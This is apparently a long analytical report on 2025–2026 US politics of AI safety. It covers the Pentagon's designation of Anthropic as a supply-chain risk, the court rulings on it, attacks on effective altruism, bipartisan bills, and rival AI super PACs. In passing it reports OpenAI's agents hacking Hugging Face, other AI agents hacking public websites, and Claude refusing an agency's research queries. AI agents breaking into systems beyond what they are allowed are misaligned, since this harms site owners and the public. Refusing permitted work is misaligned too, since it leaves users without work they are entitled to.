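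In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen how AI would change surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. One section of the memorandum was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

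Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for saboteurs and other hostile suppliers. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

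Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. His post did not mention effective altruism, but a little over an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of cloaking itself in the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. He also mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

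Agencies began to comply the same day. State Department officials told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "[p]er POTUS", meaning on the president's orders. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission employee who wanted to use Claude was turned down on Saturday, February 28.

The Pentagon wrote down its reasons only afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, completed a four-page memo on March 2. He concluded that the risk from Anthropic had grown for four reasons:

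- It insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It wanted an approval role in military operations.
- It became hostile in the press while negotiations were going on.
- Its leaders questioned how the military had used Claude during an active operation.

Effective altruism is not on this list. Michael is unlikely to have believed that he was negotiating with a saboteur, because on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, he emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here" on a contract.

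### Two courts on the government's motive

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws to impose it. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. She found that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers had argued at a July hearing that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque". AI safety researchers have made a similar point for years, but it applies to every company's models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" systems, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

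But on September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers risks from "any person" and, in the majority's view, does not require bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge would have required malice under this law too.

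Lin considered a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a disputed operation, and found little of substance in either. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's use in the operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

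The two laws explain why the judges disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about motive. Lin found retaliation for public criticism. The appeals court found no connection to Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety and concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). When the same court declined to suspend the designation in April, it had already said that a refusal by Anthropic prompted it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

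Under both accounts, the government acted for reasons other than Anthropic's links to effective altruism. A company without such links might well have received the same treatment if it had refused the same term and complained about it in the newspapers.

In the autumn, Lin's injunction still blocked one designation, while the other let the Pentagon remove Claude from its own contracts. Anthropic was challenging the ruling against it, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a November 13 analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

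### The September campaign

Effective altruism itself became a target in September 2026. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Peter Singer traces the attacks to the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, and Amodei's essay three days later. Singer thinks the movement's concern with catastrophes, not its charity work, angered the Trump administration.

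Trump responded by calling the danger a hoax, and his officials attacked the people who warned of it. Michael's office at the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Scribner reports that Michael told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". By September 17, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) had described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Some coverage that month presented Hegseth's attack on their "sanctimonious rhetoric" as new, but he had written it in February.

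David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" was part of the same campaign and echoes President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a military-industrial complex, in which arms makers gained influence from the threats they were meant to counter. Sacks was suggesting that EA-linked groups likewise need the public to stay frightened. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the military software supplier Palantir, made a broader charge in The Free Press, an American opinion site. According to The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, he accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, and cited Sam Bankman-Fried as a warning that their language can hide self-interest.

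Forlini suggests that the campaign sought to discredit effective altruists in order to weaken public concern about AI before that concern led to new laws. Effective altruists are an easy target for culture-war attacks because some of them have supported open borders. The administration also feared that slower AI development would hurt the stock market. The campaign did not visibly reduce public worry, although the gap between the parties may have widened.

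### The memo

*Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on September 24 that a memo about effective altruism was circulating in the White House. A political adviser to Trump who does not work there wrote the memo. Many later reports did not make this clear. AFP, for example, called it a "White House memo" in an article that Khaleej Times published in November. The memo's circulation among staff does not make it a statement of government policy.

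The adviser claims that effective altruists "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. The shrimp line refers to a real debate in the movement about whether shrimp can suffer. The memo also covers abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but does not directly tie Amodei to any of them. The adviser instead describes Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, along with his sister Daniela, whose husband once ran a philanthropy that funded AI safety. The adviser calls these relationships "The Anthropic knot".

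The memo is an attempt to make views on AI risk a sign of which group a person belongs to. Voters who have no opinion about alignment research probably have one about abortion or about whether shrimp matter more than families, and the memo gives Trump's allies a way to link the research to those issues. The stories that tied the Zika virus to immigration or global warming worked the same way. But the memo was written for people who already supported Trump, and few voters will read it.

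Curi and Caputo also report that months earlier, some Anthropic staff had asked whether Amodei could meet Trump. Officials discouraged the idea, and a senior official explained that Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. Of all officials' statements about Anthropic, this comes closest to an admission that an association kept someone from getting access. But "weird" could refer to Amodei's manner as easily as to his ideas. People close to the administration also complained that Anthropic employed too many Democrats, former Biden officials and "strange Californians", so effective altruism was only one of several things they disliked.

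People other than Trump's allies also disliked the movement. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and dangerous. On the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, accused Silicon Valley's elite of embracing the movement because it justified hoarding wealth.

### A dinner, an accord and a stock listing

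Amodei got his meeting with Trump three days after the memo became public, over dinner on Sunday, September 27 (Constantin, 2026, *Let's go and let's win*). CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) confirms that the dinner was private. On September 29, Anthropic and other large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the government on safety controls. Only five days earlier, Axios had reported that Trump's allies were portraying Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism".

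Trump's tone grew warmer still after Anthropic's public offering in November, which raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum in Wall Street's history. "I have a lot of respect for Dario," he told reporters on November 20, according to NDTV Profit's *'Bigger Than Industrial Revolution'* (2026). The campaign had worried some investors but had not stopped people from buying the shares, which fell about 10 percent on their first full day of trading.

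Amodei did not soften his position in return. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report from December 2, describes the proposals he sent to lawmakers on November 30. He welcomed the accord but argued that even one company abandoning its voluntary promises could endanger the public, so he asked for compulsory tests of the most advanced models and for power to block their training or use if safeguards fell behind.

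Conservative writers also kept criticizing Anthropic and effective altruism. A week after the share sale, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) called effective altruism a "bizarre, left-wing ideology". On December 1, the strongly partisan website Freedom Bunker praised Sacks for having distrusted Anthropic early, in *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Trump's allies had spent months telling their readers that Anthropic was dangerous, and the dinner Trump had enjoyed gave those readers no particular reason to change their minds.

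### The argument over coordinated funding

The critics have a serious case. A handful of donors pay for much of the research, advocacy and journalism about AI risk. *Chatbot Claude*, an AFP profile published in German by trend, notes that two of them, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also backed Anthropic's first funding round. If the same donors fund a reporter, a think tank and a former employee who all warn about AI in the same week, readers may mistake them for independent sources. The resulting laws could also protect Anthropic from smaller competitors if they are expensive to obey.

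The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed version. It claimed that effective altruists had used the July hacking incident in a "premeditated" effort to win support for slower AI development. It traced ties between EA donors and several groups involved:

- Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, the two nonprofits that helped organise the *Pacing the Frontier* statement.
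- METR and Redwood Research, the two research groups that investigated the incident.
- Individual investigators, through former employers, a marriage and accounts on the EA Forum.

AI safety has so few donors that a shared one is weak evidence of a plot. Suppose that Coefficient Giving had funded 60 percent of AI safety groups. If someone picked four groups that had never spoken to each other, there would still be an 82 percent chance that at least two had received its money. Even if a plot would always leave such a tie, a reader who thought a plot was 10 percent likely should raise that estimate to only about 12 percent after finding one.

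The same method could implicate the Review itself, because the investor Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper as a student and a fund he founded later invested in Anthropic. The Review's list of EA connections also includes a former job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which campaigns for faster technological progress.

The evidence about Coxon's resignation is stronger, because it concerns what people did. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his resignation thread, and an Encode AI lawyer reposted the thread almost at once. Wilcox adds that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for him. Coxon had clearly planned his publicity and had help with it. But people who resign in protest often brief a journalist in advance, and good publicity doesn't make a warning false. He also accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, an accusation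 the company would be unlikely to arrange.

Groups supported by Anthropic's allies owe the public disclosure of that support. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, objected to such groups appearing independent. Wilcox gives the example of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Moskovitz's philanthropy helps to fund and which has placed fellows at newspapers including the Guardian. Readers of those fellows' articles would reasonably want to know about the funding. The same issue arose in 2023 over Horizon's fellows in Congress, so the field has had time to fix it.

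Effective altruists reply that they are less unified than critics suppose. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that his organisation supports the movement without directing it, and that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years. Singer points to GiveWell's estimate that donations to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. Both replies are evidence against the memo, which treats the whole movement as an AI campaign. They are weaker against the complaint that a few donors have too much influence on AI policy, since a donor can have that influence and also fund malaria nets.

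Sacks's argument about incumbents does not depend on a conspiracy. He said in May 2025 that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but that Anthropic was exaggerating it beyond the evidence and must have an agenda. That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. In August 2026 he called a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China caught up.

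Safety rules could favour big companies mainly through fixed costs. If a compulsory test cost $20 million, it would take 0.04 percent of revenue at a company with annual sales of $50 billion, and half at a startup with sales of $40 million. The startup would avoid the cost if the rule covered only the most advanced models, as Amodei proposed. Whether the rule favours big companies therefore depends largely on where lawmakers set the threshold, and on whether they keep it there as cheaper models improve.

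Amodei's plan would also cut off China's access to American chips and data centres, and make it harder for rivals to train cheap models on the outputs of better ones. Those measures would help Anthropic's business whether or not they improved safety. But he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules, and states to keep the right to pass stricter laws, which incumbents usually oppose. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors, but Anthropic plans to try only 14 days on its own. A critic could call that hypocrisy, or conclude that Amodei won't accept a long delay unless his competitors have to accept it too.

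Most of this dispute would exist even if effective altruism never had, because Nvidia would still want to sell chips to China and startups would still worry about the cost of tests.

### How much the label caused

Officials' treatment of Anthropic changed repeatedly between 2025 and 2026 while the company's early donors and family ties stayed the same, which suggests that the effective altruism label alone does not explain those changes.

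| When | What the government did | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Signed an agreement worth up to $200 million | Agencies had praised Claude's performance |
| February–March 2026 | Banned Anthropic from federal work | It had refused two military uses in public |
| April 2026 | Discussed working together on Mythos, a new model | Anthropic had offered Mythos for cyber defence |
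| Mid-September 2026 | Attacked effective altruism by name | Amodei had called for slower development |
| Late September 2026 | Hosted Amodei and signed the accord | Other AI executives had joined his call |
| November 2026 | Praised Amodei | Anthropic had completed a record share sale |

Anthropic's EA ties stayed the same, so they cannot explain these changes by themselves. The company's refusals and warnings explain when officials turned hostile, and its useful technology and commercial success help to explain why they kept returning to it. The EA ties could still have made each dispute worse. The Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude, but Hegseth instead tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. He may have found this easier to justify against a company he could describe as ideological, though anger at Anthropic's public criticism would have been enough to motivate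 him.

The label probably mattered more in the choice of target. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed a slower pace in September, yet the memo singled out Amodei. Sources told Axios that Trump's surrogates saw him as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on AI safety. Nobody has run an experiment on how the label affects the response to a warning, but this case comes close, because several people gave similar warnings and one of them met a much harsher response. The comparison is not clean, however, because Amodei had also started the discussion with his essay and was suing the government at the time.

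Officials have affected AI safety research less than they have affected Anthropic. Christiano got his job and kept it, and both national institutes still test models for catastrophic misuse under their new names. The greater harm may be to people who want to speak out but have no lawyers. Lin found that the government's actions against Anthropic had chilled speech, and a researcher who relies on a federal grant has far more to lose from a hostile post than a company worth $1.5 trillion.

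## Votes, bills and campaign money in the United States

In 2026, the bills that members of Congress sponsored, the votes they cast and the campaign money they attracted showed a clear party split over how much to regulate AI. The parties were much less clearly divided over whether advanced models are dangerous.

### Where members stand

NOTUS, a Washington news organisation, tried to classify every member of Congress by attitude to AI and found enough public statements and bills to do so for 256 of the 535. It counted members as critical if they had sponsored safeguards or spoken sceptically about AI, as positive if they wanted deregulation to advance it, and otherwise as mixed. Among those classified, nearly 60 percent of Democrats were critical and nearly 70 percent of Republicans were positive. Fewer than 15 percent of each party held the other party's majority view.

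NOTUS emailed all the members to check its labels. It changed about a dozen Democrats from critical to mixed after their offices objected, which lowered the critical share from roughly 68 percent. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to say that the member was very positive. Democrats were evidently less comfortable being labeled critics of AI than Republicans were being labeled supporters, perhaps because Democrats also need donations from the technology industry and worry about China.

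These labels describe attitudes to AI and its regulation, not to AI risk. A senator can want faster permits for data centres and still fear that a model will help someone engineer a plague. The 279 members whom NOTUS could not place probably hold weaker views, so Congress as a whole may be less divided than the members NOTUS sorted.

The evidence that the split is new is weaker, because it comes from members of Congress's memories of 2023 and 2024. Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island told NOTUS that much of the early cooperation "ground to a halt". Don Beyer of Virginia recalled a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats who all backed its 85 recommendations. Both men are Democrats, and recommendations are easier to agree on than laws. Magaziner blames Trump's hands-off approach. If he is right, politicians follow party cues much as voters do.

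Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, measured views on AI risk more directly by grading members' statements about catastrophe. In the Congress elected in November 2026, 42 senators (42 percent) and 120 representatives (28 percent) had taken the danger seriously. Anthropic's Claude did the first round of grading. Amram then checked almost all the senators but was less thorough with the House, so the House figure is less reliable.

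### The vote on state laws

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on most state and local AI rules to Trump's budget bill. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Even Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the ban, voted against keeping it.

Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Once the ban was sure to lose, nobody gained by defending it, and many senators voted against it for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as protecting children or the powers of the states. The vote is good evidence that Republicans would not act as a bloc for the AI industry, but not that they shared safety researchers' fears.

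The industry's allies revived the ban within months, and the two wings of the right fought over it in public. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate" AI, according to Weigel's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025). Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on David Sacks, whose interests he called "fundamentally misaligned with the base". In September 2026 Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders were due to speak at the same AI conference in Washington, according to Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), while Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, largely deferred to the White House.

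### Bills with backers in both parties

At least five proposals on advanced AI had sponsors or negotiators from both parties by September 2026. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) describes several as older bills revived by that month's warnings.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation bill | Blumenthal | Hawley | Set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems |
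| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu | Moran | Let the Homeland Security Department order a dangerous model slowed or shut down |
| Frontier Act | Trahan | Obernolte | Regulate advanced AI comprehensively |
| Senate draft | Klobuchar | Cruz, Thune | Have developers test models with government experts for nuclear and biological threats |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer | Lawler | Direct NIST to adopt voluntary standards for tracking AI agents |

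Two legislators who disagree about regulation in general can still support the same bill if both prefer it to current law. For example, on a scale of AI rules from 0 (none) to 10 (a total ban), a Republican's ideal might be 2 and a Democrat's 8, while current law is at 0. A bill at 3 is closer to both ideals than current law, so both should vote for it, although NOTUS would still put them in opposite camps.

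The scale also helps explain the long fight over state laws. Suppose California already has rules at 4 and a federal bill at 3 would replace them. The bill would move a Californian Democrat further from her ideal, so she should vote against it. One House bill with a sponsor from each party combined national safety guidelines with limits on what states could do. NOTUS wrote that it might struggle to win support from either party, because views on AI in Congress now largely follow party lines.

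A bill's subject also affects who supports it. Republicans who dislike regulating business have long accepted strict controls on nuclear material and biological weapons, and the Senate draft covers those same dangers. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited AI agents that had hacked public websites in arguing for their bill. A bill on biased hiring software, by contrast, would have restarted the dispute over "woke AI".

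Bipartisan bills can be strict. Companies that broke the Kill Switch Act, whose Republican sponsor represents a Texas district, could face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The most drastic proposal, a permanent ban on superintelligence, came from two progressives, Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar.

Even so, a bill with two sponsors shows only that two members agree. Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signalled that the House would do nothing before the election. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said that only the Senate draft had a chance before 2027. Congress then left to campaign without passing any AI regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested*. Two weeks after the election, *On exporting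 agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) still described the pending bills as less polarised than most issues before Congress, but also less prominent. The parties may agree on the bills, or their leaders may not yet have bothered to fight over them.

### The two networks of money

Leading the Future, the AI industry's biggest campaign network, launched in August 2025. It runs super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot donate directly to candidates for Congress. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm gave it a combined $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

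The network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that spent more than $40 million in 2024 to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Other politicians learned from Fairshake's example that opposing an industry could end their careers. If the same threat worked for AI, a legislator could fully accept the case for AI safety and still avoid the subject.

A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to the network's affiliate, Public First Action. The company stipulated that its donations could not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), but Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, launched in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future.

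Public First's support protects candidates from one association but links them to Anthropic. A politician who accepts that support can no longer present AI safety as a cause without corporate backing, and opponents can call her Anthropic's candidate.

### Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for a House seat in Manhattan, was the first politician Leading the Future tried to defeat. He had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. The network's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told Weigel in November 2025 that Bores was acting for the effective altruism movement. Bores replied that his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman".

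The EA label was apparently more useful to the network with a political reporter than with voters. Its advertisements instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, for taking donations from its employees and for his support from rival super PACs, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. The network's strategists may have judged that Manhattan Democrats would care about a military contractor but not about a philosophical movement most of them had never heard of.

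Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Bores warned the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on June 23, by about 39 percent to 35 percent. Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First had spent about $15 million for him.

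Bores's defeat is a poor test of whether supporting AI safety loses votes. Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, so voters who cared about it did not have to choose Bores. The retiring congressman and the governor endorsed Lasher, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed him with at least $10 million, more than Leading the Future spent. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race.

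The attack may even have helped Bores. He was far from the lead when it began, and it brought him national attention and rich defenders. He finished well ahead of John F. Kennedy's grandson, who came third with about 11 percent, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. To separate the harm done by the advertisements from the help they attracted, pollsters would need to survey the same voters before and after they saw the advertisements.

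Other politicians may still have drawn the lesson Bores feared, but punishing him also cost Leading the Future donations. The Brockmans backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

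### The elections of November 3

Democrats won control of Congress. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits opposition to data centres with shaping several important races. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time of that count.

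Those totals are weak evidence of which network persuaded more voters, because Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much this can inflate a win rate. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate after the crypto industry had spent $64 million to stop him.

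Leading the Future spent more on Senator Darline Graham's race in South Carolina than on any other close general election, but she lost. Two super PACs linked to the group spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, a Republican, in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The winner, Democrat Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

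The loss is weak evidence of how voters view AI risk. Andrews campaigned against data centres and promised to protect children online, and voters angry about their electricity bills may have no view on human extinction. Democrats also did well across the country for many other reasons. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. In those races, a candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI debate paid for the candidate's advertisements.

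Public First did not choose its races at random, and even 17 randomly chosen races would leave a wide margin of error. A group that won 10 of 17 could have a true success rate from about 35 to 80 percent. Comparing each candidate's result with those of the same party's candidates in similar districts would remove much of the effect of the national swing. A safety candidate who ran three points ahead of comparable Democrats would be better evidence than one who simply won.

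Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the incoming Republican governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails.

The elections may matter most for whom they put in Congress. Democrats Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. If the strongest advocates of AI safety entering Congress are mainly Democrats, and its Republican allies lose, the issue could become partisan even if no member changes their mind. Democrats who treat the result as a mandate against "AI billionaires", as Casar did, would speed that up. Republicans have a reason to resist it, because their own strategists told Miller, Dahlkamp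 and Wendler (*Dems made Big Tech a foil*) that the party's message on AI had put voters off.

### Who gets a meeting

AI safety advocates found it much easier to meet lawmakers in September 2026 than earlier that summer. On September 4, nearly two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that politicians were busy with other things. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a few days later had more effect than the attack. Within days, dozens of lawmakers in both parties were promoting proposals, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

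Few organisations are more closely tied to the field's strange early reputation than MIRI, and its president, Nate Soares, used to struggle for lawmakers' attention. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Soares's account of a meeting planned with one representative. About six members ended up joining, and they asked questions such as "How much time do we have?" Mowshowitz also writes that a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky convinced Representative Casar of the danger.

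Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on September 16 with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Tegmark's institute had been involved in the Nya Dagbladet affair, and Cotra had worked at Open Philanthropy. A Senate subcommittee later heard from Daniel Kokotajlo and the heads of the testing groups METR and Apollo Research. One sympathetic observer called the hearing "extremely bipartisan" and said a senator had asked whether to make it illegal for AI systems to improve themselves.

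A politician can attack people who warn of a danger and still act on their warning, as Cruz did. He shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes, and in the same week he called the danger "scary stuff" and promoted the bill with Amy Klobuchar. The September campaign against effective altruists probably made it riskier for members of Congress to meet them, but the hacks and resignations made ignoring them even riskier. A member who meets them with five colleagues also takes less of the blame than one who goes alone.

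Most of this evidence comes from advocates, who benefit from seeming influential, and nobody has published a count of their meetings before and after the summer. Lawmakers also had some exposure to the subject before then, since a House subcommittee had brought AI executives and academics together with members of both parties in April.

The details of legislation in Congress could still put safety groups at a disadvantage. According to a second-hand account from ethanelasky, people drafting legislation have discussed licensing outside evaluators under conditions that might exclude METR and Apollo. One would bar evaluators that take money from funders affiliated with AI companies, and another would make evaluators wait before hiring those companies' former staff. Auditors do need rules against conflicts of interest, but AI safety has so few donors and employers that such rules could disqualify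 many of the people with the most experience of testing advanced models.

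## Strategies for keeping AI risk nonpartisan

Some AI safety groups have tried to distance themselves from political and fringe associations, while others have looked for new allies to balance them. Hardly anyone has measured the results. A funder that changes its name, for example, cannot observe how people would have treated it under the old one. The evidence therefore consists mostly of records of what happened after such changes, along with experiments on other subjects.

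### New names

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains the change mostly in terms of donors. Outsiders often thought the organisation was the same as Good Ventures, although it had begun advising other donors too. People also confused it with better-known organisations, and staff no longer published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice that "Open" had partly referred to. The emphasis on donors is plausible, because Coefficient Giving directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and over twice as much in most of 2025. But neither of its two announcements mentions effective altruism (EA), and a reader could wonder whether EA's reputation also played a part.

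The funder's new name has not stopped InfluenceWatch, a critical website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, from tracing it to its old name and to effective altruism. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, did not hide the history either. In his essay on the new name, he claimed credit for having "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015.

Local EA groups that take a neutral name can attract students who care about AI but not about malaria nets. The main objection, raised within the movement, is that new members bring their own priorities, and a group that plays down its founding ideas to seem respectable may eventually forget them. Some effective altruists complain that they have met people who finished an introductory course on AI safety without learning that anyone worried about extinction.

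Individuals have had less success than organisations at distancing themselves from EA. Khaleej Times describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in EA's early days who now keeps his distance from it, but the September memo still tied him to the movement through his sister's marriage. A flat denial is also risky, because one old donation or forum post can seem to disprove it. Someone who says which charities he gave to and when he stopped identifying with the movement is harder to contradict.

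The field has also struggled to keep control of its name. According to a hostile essay in Palladium, a political magazine, people worried about extinction first called their subject "AI safety", then moved to "AI alignment" when people worried about smaller harms adopted the first term, and lost the second as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky then proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which never caught on, and the essay says the best-understood name is now "doomer", which their opponents chose. The essay exaggerates, since many researchers still use both older terms, but nobody can stop other people from using a name.

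Renaming a policy seems to work better than renaming the people behind it. Trump refused to slow AI down but agreed to the White House accord on safety controls. In *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the trick is often to call the whole effort "something else". The deal could satisfy both sides because one cared mostly about how it sounded and the other about what was in it. But a president who accepts safety measures because they sound like winning can drop them once they don't. Mowshowitz expected Trump's new warmth towards Amodei to flip at least five times within a year.

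### Openness about ties

Suppose that admitting a tie to effective altruism lowers trust in a group by 5 points, while hiding it lowers trust by 20 points if a journalist finds out and not at all otherwise. Hiding the tie then preserves more trust on average only if the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. In AI safety the chance is usually much higher, because forum posts, conference talks and published grants record these ties.

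The student campaign Irreplaceable shows how undisclosed ties can come out in the press. It launched in August 2026 with veterans of climate groups, offered organisers $2,000 a week, and recruited students to lead walkouts at more than 100 colleges. Its website named two funds but no donors. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reported that one of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety, and that the founder of an AI safety fellowship had described the campaign as originating there. Many campaigns keep their donors private, and Protos clearly dislikes this one, but a short disclosure on the website would have left the reporter with much less to reveal.

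Prominent figures in effective altruism (EA) responded to attacks on the movement in autumn 2026 by speaking openly about it. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the attacks had made people curious about EA and were a chance to explain it. He thought its ideas were "just strange enough" that people sometimes honestly misunderstood them. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, admitted that the movement sometimes fails to explain itself because it has no leader or spokesperson. Singer wrote in a newspaper column that he had at first taken the Pentagon's slogan against effective altruism for satire, and asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness.

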